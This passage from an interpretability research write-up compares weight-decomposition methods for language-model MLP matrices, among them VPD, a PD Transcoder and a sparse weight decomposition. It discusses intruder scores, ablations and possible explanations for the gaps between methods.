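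But the pattern across models suggests the opposite. Relative to rank, the excess was greatest on GPT-2 small, where VPD did best, and smallest on Qwen, where VPD was near chance. The true number of subcomponents might not grow with rank, though, and the models differ in other respects. Capacity may have contributed but is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Cao and colleagues attribute VPD's poor scores to the distance between the matrix and the model's output. VPD gets its information about an internal matrix from changes in the final predictions, which pass through every later layer. Their local loss avoids this and improves the scores on Gemma. But distance alone cannot explain the gap between GPT-2 and Gemma. VPD scored 0.37 on the GPT-2 layer and 0.20 on the Gemma layer, although nearly the same number of blocks follow each (eleven in GPT-2 and twelve in Gemma).

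The information available to the gates could matter more. Cao and colleagues define VPD's importance values as a function of the matrix's own input. For Gemma's down-projection, that input is the neurons' activations, after the layer has discarded much of the residual stream's information. They give the same reason for the PD Transcoder's poor score on this matrix, where most parts responded only to a few unrelated tokens. ASPD's gates read the residual stream directly, as an ordinary transcoder would, so the 0.29 is weak evidence about ordinary transcoders on Gemma. This explanation fits Qwen less well, since the PD Transcoder did best there while reading only the matrix's input.

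VPD's importance predictor was small as well. For Gemma and Qwen, it used vectors of 1,024 numbers, narrower than either model's residual stream, to produce 36,864 importance values. In the running example, Bushnaq and colleagues used vectors of 2,048 numbers for a model whose residual stream has 768, and they expect larger models to need larger predictors. Cao and colleagues also trained VPD on less than a sixth as much text and used the same loss weights for all three models.

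The loss weights are a particular concern because VPD is very sensitive to the weight of the importance penalty. Cao and colleagues partly addressed this by testing a version that automatically adjusts the penalty to reach the target sparsity, but it scored slightly worse than before, with 0.34 on GPT-2 and 0.20 on Qwen. They did not vary the predictor's size or the capacity. Running VPD on the Gemma matrix with a few thousand subcomponents and a predictor that also takes the residual stream as input would distinguish between several of these explanations.

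### What the sum requirement and the masks do

Cao and colleagues also tried adding VPD's requirements to the PD Transcoder and removing them from VPD. These are again intruder scores.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| with the sum requirement | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| with random masks | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| VPD with a local loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
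| without the sum requirement | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| without masks | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Dropping the sum requirement makes little difference to VPD's scores. Adding it hurts the PD Transcoder, as expected from the calculation above, because gates that depend on the sign of the reading push the sum towards $2W$. The harm may come more from the PD Transcoder's parts being unable to meet the requirement than from the requirement itself.

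The PD Transcoder performs at about chance on GPT-2 and Qwen when masks are applied. This could mean its readable parts do not work independently, so switching on supposedly inactive ones spoils the output. We would expect this from the earlier arithmetic, since there are 24,576 parts in a matrix of rank 768. But the training set-up also makes the test harder than necessary, because a decomposition does better on the mask test when its surplus parts die, and the PD Transcoder's loss keeps reviving them. Cao and colleagues think the mask test may still be valuable, partly because it discourages feature splitting, but say that building it into ASPD would take substantial work.

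### Matching a transcoder without extra parts

An independent comparison by Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, supports part of Cao and colleagues' diagnosis. They used several methods to replace one MLP down-projection in GPT-2 small. VPD with its original loss improved slowly, then levelled off at a worse prediction loss than the other methods. A version trained on the matrix's own output reached the same prediction loss as the others. Like Cao and colleagues, they decomposed a single matrix of an existing model, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 together. VPD's original loss may suit the joint problem better, since a single matrix often has only a small effect on the predictions.

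Yan and colleagues' own method reaches the same prediction loss without an overcomplete set of parts. It approximates a weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each part is still a rank-one matrix, but it reads from only a few inputs and writes to only a few outputs. When they applied the method to the down-projections of all twelve GPT-2 blocks, it produced 9,208 parts, or about 767 per matrix, just under the maximum rank of 768. At the setting they compared with transcoders and VPD, the two matrices together have half as many nonzero weights as the original.

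Here every part is used on every token, and the connections are sparse. To find the parts behind a behaviour, such as choosing the right pronoun, Yan and colleagues rank them by their estimated effect and keep the top few. The resulting circuits had fewer nonzero weights than those from a transcoder or VPD with the same prediction loss. The parts are not unique, and Yan and colleagues warn against assuming that each has one meaning or works independently.
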